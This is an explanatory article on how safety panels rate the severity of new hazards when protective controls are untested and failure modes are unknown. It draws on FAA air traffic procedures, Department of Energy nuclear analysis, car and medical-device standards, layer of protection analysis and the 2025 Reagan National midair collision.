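# Rating the severity of new hazards when controls are untested and failure modes are unknown

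## How safety panels rate a hazard

Organisations that run dangerous systems, such as air traffic services, armed forces and space agencies, ask panels of specialists to rate hazards before they change equipment or procedures, and again when something unexpected appears in service. A panel judges how bad the outcome of a hazard could be and how probable that outcome is. Managers use these ratings to decide whether the change goes ahead, and on what conditions. The panel has years of records for familiar equipment but may have none for a new system. It must then rate severity even though nobody has yet shown that the protections work or documented how the system fails.

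The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Its air traffic staff follow a step-by-step procedure in the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), the source for most of what follows.

### The vocabulary, on a sloping driveway

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a heavy car parked on a steep driveway with people walking on the pavement below. A failure mode is a particular way in which something fails to do its job. The car's parking brake might never grip, or it might grip at first and let go an hour later, and these are different failure modes. The cause is what leads to the failure, such as a stretched cable or a driver pulling the lever only halfway.

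The outcome, which the FAA calls the "effect", is what happens at the bottom of the drive, such as a dented gatepost or a dead pedestrian. Severity is how bad that outcome is, and likelihood is how probable it is, for example per night of parking. Assessors rate the two separately because a death is equally severe whether it happens once in ten years or once in ten thousand.

A control is anything meant to prevent the outcome or reduce the harm, such as leaving the car in gear or putting a wooden wedge under the wheel. A wedge that the owner intends to buy is a planned control. Once it is under the wheel, it is in place, and once someone has watched it hold this car on this slope, it is verified. Official usage varies, even within one agency, so the word "control" alone is little evidence that a measure is already protecting anyone. The FAA's agency-wide *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023)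 treats "control" and "mitigation" as synonyms, so a control may be something an office is still developing. The FAA's air traffic manual uses "control" only for means that already reduce the hazard, and calls a planned measure a "safety requirement".

### The panel's work in order

Under the FAA's agency-wide policy, the process starts when someone plans a change that affects an aviation hazard, or when monitoring finds a possible new hazard or a control that is not working. For air traffic, the office proposing the change and a neutral facilitator then choose the panel. It may include controllers, maintenance technicians, software engineers, human factors specialists and union representatives, with pilots and other outsiders advising. The panel assesses how much risk the change brings and leaves it to others to decide whether the change is worth having.

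The panel starts by describing the system. The FAA requires it to use the 5M model, a checklist that covers the mission, the people, the machine, the management (rules and procedures) and the "media" (the surroundings in which everything operates). The description also specifies the system state, which is the set of conditions the panel assumes when it rates a hazard, such as cloud or clear sky, heavy or light traffic, and main or back-up power. The same hazard can carry a different risk in each state.

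Next the panel identifies hazards. It may brainstorm with what-if questions. It may instead use failure mode and effect analysis, which starts with a failed part and works out the effects on the rest of the system, or fault tree analysis, which starts with the unwanted event and works back to the faults that could cause it. The panel records the results in a hazard analysis worksheet. The FAA wants the worksheet to cover every aspect of the operation, because panels tend to focus on one danger and overlook a worse one elsewhere.

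The panel then lists the controls. The FAA allows only controls that are already in operation and have been shown to work. The panel justifies each one, for example by citing the paragraph of the order that an air traffic controller must follow or by explaining how a piece of equipment reduces the risk.

A safety panel rates a hazard's severity before its likelihood. A hazard may have several outcomes, and the panel rates each one it finds credible, which roughly means reasonable to expect and not merely possible. The FAA's severity scale has five levels.

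| Level | What it covers | Example with two crewed aircraft in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Little or no effect on the service, no immediate safety consequence | A traffic conflict with no threat of collision |
| Minor | Someone has to intervene, with ample time or distance to spare | Closer than normal, but more than 500 feet apart |
| Major | An accident is possible if nobody acts, but never becomes imminent | Between 100 and 500 feet apart, closing fast, noticed late or not at all by controllers |
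| Hazardous | An accident is imminent without immediate action, or one happens without a death or substantial damage to the airframe | Less than 100 feet apart, with chance preventing the collision |
| Catastrophic | An accident with at least one death | A fatal mid-air collision |

The US Department of Defense uses four severity levels in its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012). Catastrophic means death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical means permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal means an injury or illness that causes at least one lost working day, moderate reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 or more. Negligible is anything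 below that.

The military scale grades hazards by the harm done, while most of the FAA's scale grades them by the safety margin that was left. An event can therefore be rated "hazardous" on the FAA's scale even if nobody was hurt and nothing broke, and a panel can rate a near miss high without arguing about how much harm a collision would have done. Both scales are limited at the top, since one death is enough for the highest category and neither has a further level for a hundred deaths or a thousand.

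Likelihood is, where data exist, a division. The panel takes the number of times it expects the outcome and divides by the number of operations, flight hours or equipment hours in which the outcome could occur. Three expected occurrences in 20 million operations, for instance, make a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The FAA sorts such rates into five bands:

- Frequent: at least once in 1,000.
- Probable: less often than that, but at least once in 100,000.
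- Remote: at least once in 10 million, which is where the example falls.
- Extremely remote: at least once in a billion.
- Extremely improbable: rarer still.

When there are no data, the panel is supposed to look for a similar change or build a model before resorting to expert judgement. The FAA also warns panels that a historical count of zero does not mean the future likelihood is zero.

### The risk matrix

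A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. The panel finds the risk level in the cell where its two ratings meet. In the FAA's version, red cells are high risk, yellow is medium and green is low. Panels plot every credible outcome, because a moderate outcome that happens often can have a higher risk level than a severe one that almost never happens.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces a complete example from an older British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56 Issue 2, in which class A is the most serious and class D the least.

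| | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable | Incredible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A | A | B | C | C |
| Critical | A | A | B | C | C | D |
| Marginal | A | B | C | C | D | D |
| Negligible | B | C | C | D | D | D |

Moving one row down often puts the accident in a milder class, so it usually matters whether a panel rates an outcome catastrophic or critical. The top row never reaches D, the mildest class, so a catastrophic accident needs some attention from a manager however unlikely it is. The grid is coarse, though, and a single cell can cover a hundredfold range of risk if the likelihood and severity bands each span a factor of ten. The UK Ministry of Defence advises against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues.

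### What follows from a rating

After plotting the risk, the panel proposes further controls, which the FAA ranks by preference. The first choice is to design the danger out, as when planners lay out an airport without intersecting runways. The second is a safety device, such as a bed of crushable material that stops an aircraft overrunning the runway. Warnings rank third, and procedures and training rank last. If the outcome is rated catastrophic or hazardous, management has to agree before a panel may rely on procedures and training alone.

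Severity also limits how far a designer can rely on a failure being unlikely. The FAA normally accepts a catastrophic outcome as medium risk if it is extremely improbable, but rates it as high risk at any likelihood if a single failure could cause it. For example, two redundant computers that share a battery can both fail if the battery does, and two that run the same software can both fail from the same bug. US certification of large aircraft follows a related principle, which requires failures with worse consequences to be rarer.

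The combined risk level affects who has to sign off. Managers from the affected organisations accept the risk of a change, but if a hazard began as high risk, the plan for reducing that risk also needs approval from the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, the FAA office that independently oversees the air traffic organisation. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise describes the matrix as a way to choose the level of management that reviews each issue. It warns that experts who know where the matrix's boundaries lie may lower their estimates, knowingly or not, so that an issue attracts less scrutiny.

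A high rating can also stop work. The FAA does not allow a proposed change to go ahead while any of its hazards remains high risk; the sponsor must reduce the risk, revise the plan or abandon it. If the high risk already exists in daily operations, the safety directorate validates the finding and then notifies the chief operating officer of the air traffic organisation, who must either accept interim measures and the remaining risk or order the operation to stop. Work on a permanent remedy follows.

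### Initial, predicted and verified risk

A hazard gets more than one rating over its life, and people who quote "the risk" of something often mean different ratings. Initial risk is the severity and likelihood with existing controls, before anyone adds the proposed ones. Predicted residual risk is the panel's estimate of what will remain once the proposed controls are in place, assuming they work. Verified residual risk, which the FAA calls simply "residual risk", is the level that monitoring has confirmed, using an observed frequency instead of an estimate.

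The panel writes a monitoring plan with measurable targets so that it can replace the prediction with a verified figure. The FAA tells panels to base these targets on milder, more common events rather than on the accident itself. For example, a panel might count how many vehicles stray onto taxiways per a given number of airport operations, because waiting for collisions would be slow and callous. Monitoring a new procedure may take only as long as people need to get used to it, while monitoring new rules on the spacing between aircraft may take several years.

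Managers accept the predicted residual risk before the change goes in, rather than waiting for those years to pass. Their decision therefore depends on a forecast about controls that have not yet operated. If the forecast proves wrong, the manager who accepted the risk can reconvene the panel to look for more controls, or can accept the observed level as the new prediction. The second option seems uncomfortably easy, although it requires a revised document and new signatures.

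### Where a new hazard breaks the procedure

A panel may lack the knowledge it needs to rate a new system's hazards. For example, it may have no proof that the controls work. Suppose a car parked on a steep driveway has a new kind of electronic parking brake. The maker has tested it in a workshop, but nobody has left it overnight on a slope this steep. The panel has to decide whether to count the brake as a control, and the rating may depend on that decision.

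The other gap, a missing record of how the system fails, can do more damage because a panel may not notice it. The FAA's severity examples include the glide slope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down towards the runway. If the signal disappears in cloud, the pilot breaks off the approach, and the example rating is minimal. If the same equipment in the same weather misleads the pilot about the correct height, the aircraft may hit the ground, and the rating is catastrophic. A panel that knew the signal could disappear, but had never heard of it misleading anyone, could follow every step correctly and still rate the hazard as minimal.

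When controls are untested and failure modes are unknown, assessors can use one of four rules. They can give controls no credit and rate the car as if it had no brake or wedge. They can credit only controls that have been shown to work against this hazard, which means counting the tested wedge but not the new brake. They can credit each control in proportion to the evidence for it, which gives the brake partial credit for its workshop tests. Or they can set the failure modes aside, start from the possible loss, which here is the car running over a pedestrian, and work back to what would have to go right to prevent it.

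## Rating the hazard as if no control works

Assessors who follow the strictest rule give controls no credit when they rate severity. They treat the rating as a specification that engineers use to work out how much harm the controls must prevent, and therefore how strong and well maintained the controls must be. Engineers can't use the rating this way if the assessor has already assumed that the controls work. On the sloping driveway, an owner who gives the wedge credit will conclude that the car can roll an inch at worst, and will see no reason to check the wedge.

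The most detailed version of this rule is in the US Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (DOE-STD-3009-2014). It covers plants that handle radioactive material but are not reactors, such as waste stores and chemical processing lines. Federal regulations require the contractor that runs such a plant to analyse its safety in writing, and the standard is one method the department accepts. The contractor's analysts rate each accident first without controls ("unmitigated analysis") and then with them.

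### The nuclear procedure, step by step

The analysts first list the hazardous materials in the plant, in the largest quantities it will hold, and the energy sources that could disperse them. They then write a scenario for each event that could start an accident, such as a fire, a spill, an earthquake or an aircraft crash. In each scenario they assume that there are no preventive controls, which make a release less likely, and no mitigative controls, which reduce the harm from a release. They are not allowed to count ventilation filters, sprinklers or an operator who notices the problem and steps in. They also can't count most administrative controls, which are rules that people have to follow, such as a limit on the combustible material in a room.

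The analysts also rate likelihood as if no control works. They generally give the accident the same likelihood as the event that starts it, and they do not multiply this by the chance that a preventive control fails. If human error starts the accident, they normally put it in the most frequent band, above one in a hundred per year, unless they can justify a lower one.

The analysts next estimate the consequences for three groups of people. For workers inside the facility they use judgement, because a calculated dose would depend too much on where each person was standing. They may not base this estimate mainly on a worker's ability to run away. For the other two groups they imagine a worker 100 metres from the release and an adult member of the public at the point of highest exposure, usually on the site boundary. They compare the estimates with the thresholds below. The rem is a unit of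 radiation dose, and the department puts natural background radiation in the United States at about 0.36 rem a year. Toxic chemicals have separate thresholds.

| Consequence level | Member of the public | Worker 100 metres away | Worker inside the facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 rem or more | 100 rem or more | Prompt death, serious injury or significant exposure |
| Moderate | 5 to 25 rem | 25 to 100 rem | No set threshold |
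| Low | Under 5 rem | Under 25 rem | No set threshold |

The thresholds determine which controls the plant must have. If the public dose exceeds 25 rem, the department's "evaluation guideline", the contractor must apply "safety class" controls, the highest classification. Between 5 and 25 rem, the contractor should consider them and explain the decision. A dose of 100 rem to the worker 100 metres away calls for "safety significant" controls, the next classification down. That classification also covers controls against death or serious injury inside the facility, and controls that add a major layer of protection.

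The department normally requires the contractor to have classified controls above the thresholds, even if the accident is extremely unlikely. However, it allows a full probabilistic study to inform the decision when safety class controls would cost too much or nobody can find practical ones.

When choosing controls, the analysts first look for ways to reduce the amount of hazardous material in the plant. They then prefer equipment to rules, passive equipment (a thick wall) to active equipment (a fan), and prevention to mitigation. The plant's operating limits and surveillance requirements must protect the controls they choose.

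Finally, the analysts repeat the accident analysis, this time assuming the chosen controls work. Preventive controls now lower the likelihood of the accident, and mitigative controls lower the dose. Unless the preventive controls stop the release altogether, the recalculated dose must be below 25 rem for the public and below 100 rem for the worker at 100 metres.

### One release, with numbers

Suppose an explosion hits a room containing 2,000 grams of radioactive powder. The two formulas for the dose appear in the Department of Energy's *Session III* (2015), a set of training slides on the standard:

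Source term = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

Dose = source term × dilution factor × breathing rate × dose coefficient

The source term is the amount of breathable material that gets out of the building. The dilution factor, χ/Q, is the concentration in the air where someone is standing divided by the rate of release. The department supplies some of the values below. The others are round numbers assumed for this example and do not describe any real plant.

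| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Material at risk | 2,000 g | Assumed |
| Damage ratio (share of the material the accident affects) | 1.0 | Department's default |
| Airborne release fraction | 0.1 | Assumed |
| Respirable fraction (share of airborne particles small enough to inhale) | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Leak path factor (share that escapes the building) | 1.0 | Required in the unmitigated run |
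| Dilution factor at 100 metres | 0.0035 s/m³ | Department's default |
| Dilution factor at the site boundary | 0.0005 s/m³ | Assumed |
| Breathing rate | 0.00033 m³/s | Department's value |
| Dose coefficient | 2,000,000 rem per gram inhaled | Assumed |

The source term is 2,000 × 1.0 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 100 grams. For the worker at 100 metres, the dose is 100 × 0.0035 × 0.00033 × 2,000,000 = 231 rem. At the boundary, the same calculation with the smaller dilution factor gives 33 rem. Both doses are in the high band, so the plant needs safety class controls for the public and safety significant controls for the worker.

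The second run adds a ventilation system whose filters stop 99.9 per cent of the particles, and assumes the system survives the explosion. The leak path factor falls from 1.0 to 0.001, and the doses fall to 0.23 rem and 0.033 rem, which shows that the filters are enough.

An assessor who had assumed from the start that the filters worked would have recorded only the doses of 0.23 and 0.033. Neither reaches a threshold, so the assessor would have had no reason under the thresholds to classify any control, including the filters. The plant could then have let the filters deteriorate while its safety analysis still listed a dose that depended on them. This circularity is the best argument for the strict rule, and it applies even to filters that have passed every test.

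When the department's analysts have no technical basis for saying that an accident would spare part of the material, they assume it affects all of it. They may replace most defaults with a lower figure if they can defend it, but larger departures need fuller justification. For the site boundary, they assume weather that dilutes the plume so poorly that only about 5 per cent of conditions would give a higher dose. They also may not lower the estimated dose to allow for the chance that nobody is standing in the plume.

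### What the analysts may still assume

Even a rating that assumes no control works has to take some things about the plant as given in order to define the accident, such as the building's layout, or that a ruptured tank does not burst the undamaged one beside it. The Department of Energy calls such assumptions initial conditions. In answers dated April 2026, its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* contrasts them with a "parking lot scenario", in which all the plant's material is available for the accident to act on.

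Analysts may count a passive feature if the accident does not affect it, or if they have assessed that it would survive. For example, if a container can withstand a drop, they can assume that its contents stay inside when it is dropped. They can also count a permanently installed soft floor, without working out what would have happened on concrete. Guidance on criticality accidents, which are accidental nuclear chain reactions, is similar. Under *Need For Consideration Of Beyond Design Basis Accidents*, a section of that guidance, analysts may count a radiation shield when they estimate workers' doses if they can show that it survives the earthquake that set off the reaction. Building filtration is also passive, but the department explicitly excludes it because it reduces the amount that leaks out.

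To deal with the circularity, the department requires analysts to document each assumption and decide whether it needs protecting. If a passive feature prevents significant consequences, they must classify it as safety class or safety significant, just as they would a control chosen later. If someone removes the protection, analysts can no longer rely on the assumption. The soft floor can lower the rating, but the plant must then maintain the floor.

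Inventory limits are harder to defend in the unmitigated run, which excludes even a tested filter. A limit on how much radioactive material a room may hold is an administrative control that staff must remember to obey, and the department ranks such controls below equipment. Analysts may still count the limit if the plant adopts it as a specific, protected control. In the worked example, a limit of 200 grams instead of 2,000 divides every dose by ten. The worker at 100 metres then receives 23 rem and the person at the boundary 3.3 rem, and both ratings drop from high to low.

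The Department of Energy gives two reasons for letting analysts assume that inventory limits hold. The limits define the starting conditions for the analysis, and analysts have historically been allowed to use them. The first reason is fair, since 200 grams of powder is a smaller hazard than 2,000. The second is only precedent. The department does not allow the same assumption for limits on combustible material, arguing that they are not inherent to the facility and would favour rules over available equipment. Much the same could be said of inventory limits, which also work only as long as people follow them.

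These exceptions reopen the dispute the strict rule was meant to settle. Once analysts may count a container they have shown to survive, they have to argue about what evidence is enough to show it. For passive features, the strict rule is close to the rule that credits only verified controls. The two rules still differ on active controls, because the strict rule gives no credit in the unmitigated run to a sprinkler with a perfect test record, although it gives full credit to a container that passes an assessment.

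Evidence that a control works in general may not show that it will work in a particular accident. Certified transport containers, for instance, are designed to withstand several kinds of accident, and a separate standard lets analysts leave out their contents when deciding a plant's overall hazard category. In an answer added in June 2026, the Department of Energy explains that this exclusion does not extend to the accident analysis. There, analysts have to show that the containers would work in the particular accident, because a plant can present hazards that the containers' designers did not consider.

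### Cars and medical software

Car engineers follow a comparable rule. Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, covers hazard analysis for electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales, which the consultancy Kugler Maag describes as the severity of the injury, how often the driving situation arises, and whether someone can still manage the situation and avert injury. Together, the three ratings give an integrity level, which determines how demanding the system's safety requirements will be.

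ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate hazards as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms, including any that are planned or that earlier versions of the product already had. For example, an electric power steering unit may have a monitor that cuts the motor if it starts to turn the wheel by itself. The engineers rate the self-steering as if the monitor did not exist, even if the same monitor has worked for years in the previous model. They consider the monitor later, when they decide how the system will meet its safety goals. During the rating, they can take account of a measure outside the system, such as a separate stability control, if it is available and sufficiently independent.

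IEC 62304, the medical software standard published in 2006 and amended in 2015, requires manufacturers to put software into class A, B or C. Class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, and class B is for software that could contribute to lesser injury. When manufacturers classify software, they must set the probability of a software failure at 1, because engineers have no agreed statistical method for estimating how often a given program will fail.

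Even if the software is certain to fail, something outside it may still protect the patient. For example, if an infusion pump's software could cause a fatal overdose, a dose check within that software cannot lower its class, but a mechanical valve that restricts the flow can, provided it brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. Under the 2006 text, only hardware could do this, and it could lower the class by one step. Since the amendment, manufacturers can also count other external measures, including an independent software system or a procedure that medical staff follow.

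The three standards differ on which controls can count when a hazard is rated. For a nuclear plant, the distinction is mainly between passive protection, which can count and may be part of the plant itself, and active protection, which does not. For cars and medical software, only controls outside the system can count. A new kind of fail-safe built into a steering unit therefore cannot lower the rating under ISO 26262, however simple and passive it is. A hospital procedure can lower a software class under IEC 62304, although nuclear analysts would have to leave it out.

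The difference makes sense because engineers can test a container by dropping it, whereas a bug that makes software give the wrong dose may also disable the check that should have caught it. For software, they therefore have more reason to ask whether the protection is separate than whether it has moving parts. Separateness also seems the more useful test for a system with unknown failure modes, because an assessor can often establish that two things share no parts or code without knowing how either fails. The test is incomplete, since an independent control may still be useless against a failure nobody foresaw.

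### If everything comes out catastrophic

One objection to this method is that almost any powerful system looks catastrophic without its protections. Any car parked on a hill, for example, could kill someone if its brakes were removed. If a panel gives forty hazards the top rating, the managers who read its worksheet cannot tell which to deal with first, and they may stop paying attention to top ratings.

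The nuclear standard partly supports this. The Department of Energy does not normally require analysts to calculate an unmitigated dose that will clearly be far above the guideline, because they already know that the plant needs safety class controls. A release that would give the public 300 rem can therefore carry the same rating as one that would give 30,000 rem, and finding out which is worse would require a calculation that analysts are allowed to skip.

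But the rating does not always end up at the top. According to the Department of Energy, many existing plants on large sites can show that even their worst accidents would give less than 5 rem at the boundary, so they need no further accident analysis to decide on safety class controls. Quantity and distance limit the harm there even with every filter switched off. The objection is stronger for systems without such a physical limit, such as a program that controls a drug pump or an AI model that testers run with its safeguards switched off.

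Defenders of the rule answer that the rating is not meant as a forecast. The Department of Energy states that it uses the 25 rem figure to identify controls that will avert or reduce the accident, and that it neither expects nor permits anyone to receive that dose. Its *Dose Comparison Calculations*, part of an appendix to the previous version of the standard, says that the unmitigated release calculation leaves out safety features, and that estimates of how the plant would actually behave in an accident should come from the mitigated one. On this view, 231 rem and 0.23 rem do not conflict, because the first is used to show that the plant needs good filters and the second is a rough estimate, for the public, of the dose with those filters in place.

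This answer is sound for some decisions, and the department follows it when deciding whether to accept a risk. If no workable control can bring an existing plant below the guideline, the department asks the contractor to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It also recommends comparing the cautious calculation with one that uses average or best-estimate values, though the contractor can skip the detailed comparison for a plant with less than five years left to run. A manager deciding which of several plants to repair first would also do better with the mitigated figures.

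A new hazard, however, may have no reliable mitigated figure. The filter in the example was credited with a factor of a thousand because people know what such filters do. When a control is untested, the panel can fill in the unmitigated column but can only guess at the mitigated one. Under the strict rule, the panel still knows that the system needs strong protection, but it cannot yet say which of the forty top-rated hazards the existing protection already handles.

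## Counting only controls that have been shown to work

A panel that gives no credit for any control may rate forty hazards as catastrophic and have no way to rank them. Many panels therefore compromise by counting only verified controls. They reason that real systems have defences, so a rating that ignores the proven ones does not describe the system in use.

In the FAA's example ratings, losing one radio frequency in light traffic can be rated as low as minimal, because the pilot switches to another. Losing several at once in heavy traffic is rated hazardous, because two aircraft may pass within 100 feet of each other. A panel that ignored the spare frequencies would have to rate both failures as if pilots and controllers could not talk at all.

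The rule also excludes controls that are only planned. Managers run out of money, suppliers deliver late, and people lose interest once the change is running. If managers decide not to build a planned control, the FAA's procedure requires someone to ask the panel's members whether their predictions still hold, and the panel meets again if the predictions do not.

### From recommendation to control

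The FAA's air traffic manual requires controls to have "demonstrated effectiveness", so a protective measure can have one of three statuses, and its status determines which ratings it can lower.

| Status | What it means | Ratings it can lower |
|---|---|---|
| Safety recommendation | An idea in the panel's document that nobody has to carry out | None |
| Safety requirement | A planned measure that a manager has signed for | Predicted residual risk |
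| Control | A measure in operation that has been shown to work | Initial risk and everything after it |

Suppose an airport plans to install a new alarm that warns controllers when a vehicle strays onto a runway. The panel rates the initial risk as if the alarm did not exist. It then makes the alarm a safety requirement, and a manager with the power to fund the alarm signs the requirement. The airport has to install the alarm by the time the change takes effect, even if the risk is medium or low.

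The airport must also keep objective evidence that it installed the alarm. The FAA defines such evidence as documented proof from observation, measurement, testing or other means, and rules out circumstantial evidence. Staff then monitor the results against the panel's targets. If the alarm meets them, it becomes part of the operating system, and the next panel to study that runway can count it from the start. If someone later alters or removes the alarm, the airport has to repeat the risk assessment.

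A weak point in this sequence is that the manager can accept a disappointing result as the new prediction. The alarm can then meet the relaxed prediction and, apparently, become a control. A later panel would need to look up how well the alarm performed, because they could not learn this from its status alone.

If equipment fails in a way nobody foresaw, technicians may make an emergency repair with a temporary fix before the risk assessment is complete. They have two days to report the fix, and the official who authorised it has 30 days to complete the assessment. Until then, people may depend heavily on a fix that does not yet count as a proven control.

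### What changed between editions

The definition is at least ten years old. The FAA (2016) already required controls to be in operation and to "have been demonstrated to be effective", and the wording is the same in the December 2022 and 2026 versions. But the FAA has changed the instructions around the definition.

In the 2022 edition, the FAA told panels to use whichever measure gave the highest credible severity. In the 2026 section on severity, the FAA drops that instruction and asks the panel to explain in writing how the outcome could occur and why the chosen level is appropriate. The FAA also now says that panels "must", rather than "should", take controls into account when deciding which outcomes are credible.

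Both edits give proven controls more influence over the rating, and the first removes a tie-breaker that favoured caution. A third edit has the opposite effect, because the 2026 edition tells panels to consider credible combinations of events that include the failure of controls. A panel that follows this instruction carefully will ask what happens if the alarm is broken when the vehicle strays. If a panel doesn't consider such failures, it could now give a lower rating than it would have given in 2022.

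### How chemical engineers test a barrier

Chemical engineers have a more exact way to decide whether a barrier deserves credit, called layer of protection analysis. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, set it out in a 2001 handbook. Analysts take one accident scenario at a time, with one cause and one consequence, and apply three tests to each barrier.

The barrier must be independent of the cause and of every other barrier the analysts have counted. If a tank overflows because its level sensor sticks, an alarm that reads the same sensor gets no credit. The barrier must also be effective in this scenario, meaning big enough, fast enough and strong enough. A relief valve sized for a slow rise in pressure may be useless against a runaway reaction. Finally, the barrier must be auditable, so that someone can use inspection, testing or records to check that it still performs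 as the analysts assumed.

A barrier that passes gets a number, its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. The analysts multiply:

Frequency of the accident = frequency of the cause × probability that barrier 1 fails × probability that barrier 2 fails, and so on

They usually take the probabilities from standard tables, rounded to powers of ten. A barrier normally has to work at least nine times in ten to be counted.

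| Barrier | Typical chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| Operator responding to a clear alarm with ample time | 1 in 10 |
| Ordinary automatic control, if it did not cause the problem | 1 in 10 |
| Relief valve in clean service | 1 in 100 |
| Bund (a wall around a tank to hold spills) | 1 in 100 |
| Dedicated automatic shutdown system | 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, depending on its design and testing |

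Suppose a tank's level control fails once in ten years and petrol starts to overflow. The alarm that alerts the operator fails 1 time in 10, the separate shutdown system that closes the inlet fails 1 time in 100, and the bund that holds any spill fails 1 time in 100. The frequency of a serious fire is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million per year.

An auditor finds that the alarm uses the same sensor as the level control, so the alarm loses its credit and the figure rises to one in 100,000. A chemist then points out that falling petrol evaporates, and that the vapour can drift over the bund and ignite. For that scenario the bund loses its credit too, and the figure rises to one in a thousand. The estimate is now a thousand times worse than the original, although the equipment hasn't changed and the bund may have passed every inspection.

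These analysts normally give no separate credit for training, written procedures, signs or routine maintenance, because these affect how well the real barriers work. The FAA's 2022 examples of controls, however, include completed training, management oversight and preventive maintenance, alongside radar and warning systems. An air traffic panel could therefore list a controller's visual scan, the controller's training and the supervisor's oversight as three controls. A chemical engineer would probably count one barrier at most, because all three may fail if the controller misses an aircraft.

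### Fitted and effective

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires two checks on every risk control. The manufacturer verifies that the control is in the device, then that it reduces the risk, and records both results.

An infusion pump, for example, may have a detector that stops the flow if an air bubble enters the line. An inspector can check that the control is present by confirming that pumps leaving the factory contain the detector and the right version of its software. A pump that passes this inspection may still fail to stop when it should, so engineers test it by injecting bubbles of known sizes and seeing whether it stops before the air reaches the patient. If the control includes an alarm, they may also need to find out whether nurses notice it on a noisy ward.

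The manufacturer must also check whether the control creates new dangers. For example, a detector that is too sensitive may keep interrupting a drug the patient cannot go without.

The FAA also asks for both kinds of evidence, but distinguishes them less clearly. Whoever monitors a change must verify that the protective measures are in place and "functioning as designed", which for equipment means staying within its design limits. A bubble detector could meet that standard and still miss a dangerous bubble smaller than its designers had considered. The FAA relies on performance targets to reveal such problems, and staff usually measure performance against them after the change has taken effect.

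### When the failure is new

A control's record covers only the kinds of failure it has already faced. The FAA divides equipment failures into loss of function, where a service disappears, and malfunction, where the service continues but is wrong. A back-up transmitter may have an excellent record against loss of function, but it may never switch on if the main transmitter starts sending a false signal, because the main transmitter still appears to be working.

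Whether a control works also depends on the conditions. In the FAA's examples, misleading approach guidance is a minimal hazard on a clear day, because the crew notices the error and lands by eye. The rating can rise to major on a clear night and to catastrophic in cloud. Thousands of successful landings on clear days would show that crews can land by eye in those conditions, but would not be evidence that they can do so in cloud.

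The FAA says each control should apply directly to the hazard in question, and the panel has to confirm its "use, applicability, and availability". For a new hazard, however, a panel can read "demonstrated" in two ways. If it means demonstrated against this exact failure, hardly any control qualifies, and the panel ends up rating the system as if nothing worked. If a good record against similar failures is enough, the panel has to judge how similar they are, which already means weighing evidence by degree.

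The manual allows the second reading, because a panel may support a control with "data and/or a rationale". Citing an order, for instance, proves that a procedure exists, but it is weak evidence that people follow the procedure and weaker evidence that the procedure would stop a kind of accident its writers hadn't considered.

### How much proof is enough

The FAA sets no minimum number of tests, but testers can calculate how many a given claim needs. If a barrier has a probability p of failing each time, the chance that it survives n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below p, testers need this chance to be under 5 per cent, which takes roughly 3/p tests without a failure. Showing that a barrier fails less than one time in ten takes 29 such tests, less than one in a hundred takes 299, and less than one in a thousand takes 2,995. One successful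 test therefore justifies very little credit, and a longer run justifies more only if the tests resemble the real emergency.

Long experience can mislead in the same way as a small set of tests. Pilots near Washington's Reagan National Airport routinely kept clear of one another by eye, an arrangement called visual separation. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided there in the dark, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, presented the board's analysis of the accident to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The helicopter crew had twice reported the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller had approved it both times.

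Homendy explained that visual separation had worked so often that controllers could find it harder to notice when it was going wrong. The NTSB named overreliance on it among the causes, along with a helicopter route placed close to a runway approach and the FAA's failure to review its routes and data regularly. Visual separation had the kind of record that people accept as showing that a control works, whether or not a panel had ever entered it on a worksheet. The FAA's 2022 list of example controls includes pilots scanning out of the window.

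A better test would have used the near misses. FedScoop reported the board's finding that the FAA's air traffic organisation, which issues the safety manual, had "multiple opportunities" to identify the collision risk. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, a speaker told the board that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad. If the people who see a control fail don't report it, the control will seem more effective than it is, so a panel should find out how an organisation collects reports before relying on a clean record.

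### Barriers that fail together

Several barriers were supposed to keep the helicopter and the jet apart. The crew was looking out, the controller was watching both aircraft, an assistant controller was there to catch what he missed, and a conflict alert would sound if they came too close. But one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters that night, although the tower had enough staff to split the work. This raised his workload and gave his assistant extra duties.

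About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for 12 aircraft, including five helicopters that a separate controller could have taken. The assistant was writing down helicopter movements when the alert sounded, about 20 seconds before the collision. Homendy cited a study in which expert tower controllers took, on average, between 14 and 204 seconds to detect abnormal events. The controller's trust in the helicopter crew had probably also made him more comfortable dividing his attention. Although the barriers shared no wiring, a heavy workload weakened two of them, and confidence in one reduced the attention that another depended on.

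Multiplying the failure rates of several barriers understates the chance that they all fail together if some of their failures share a cause. Suppose two barriers each fail one time in a hundred. If they are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if 5 per cent of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, the chance of a joint failure is 0.0005 from the shared cause plus 0.0095² from coincidence, or about one in 1,700. Adding a third such barrier, exposed to the same cause, lowers the chance only to about one in 2,000, whereas multiplying the three failure rates would give one in a million.

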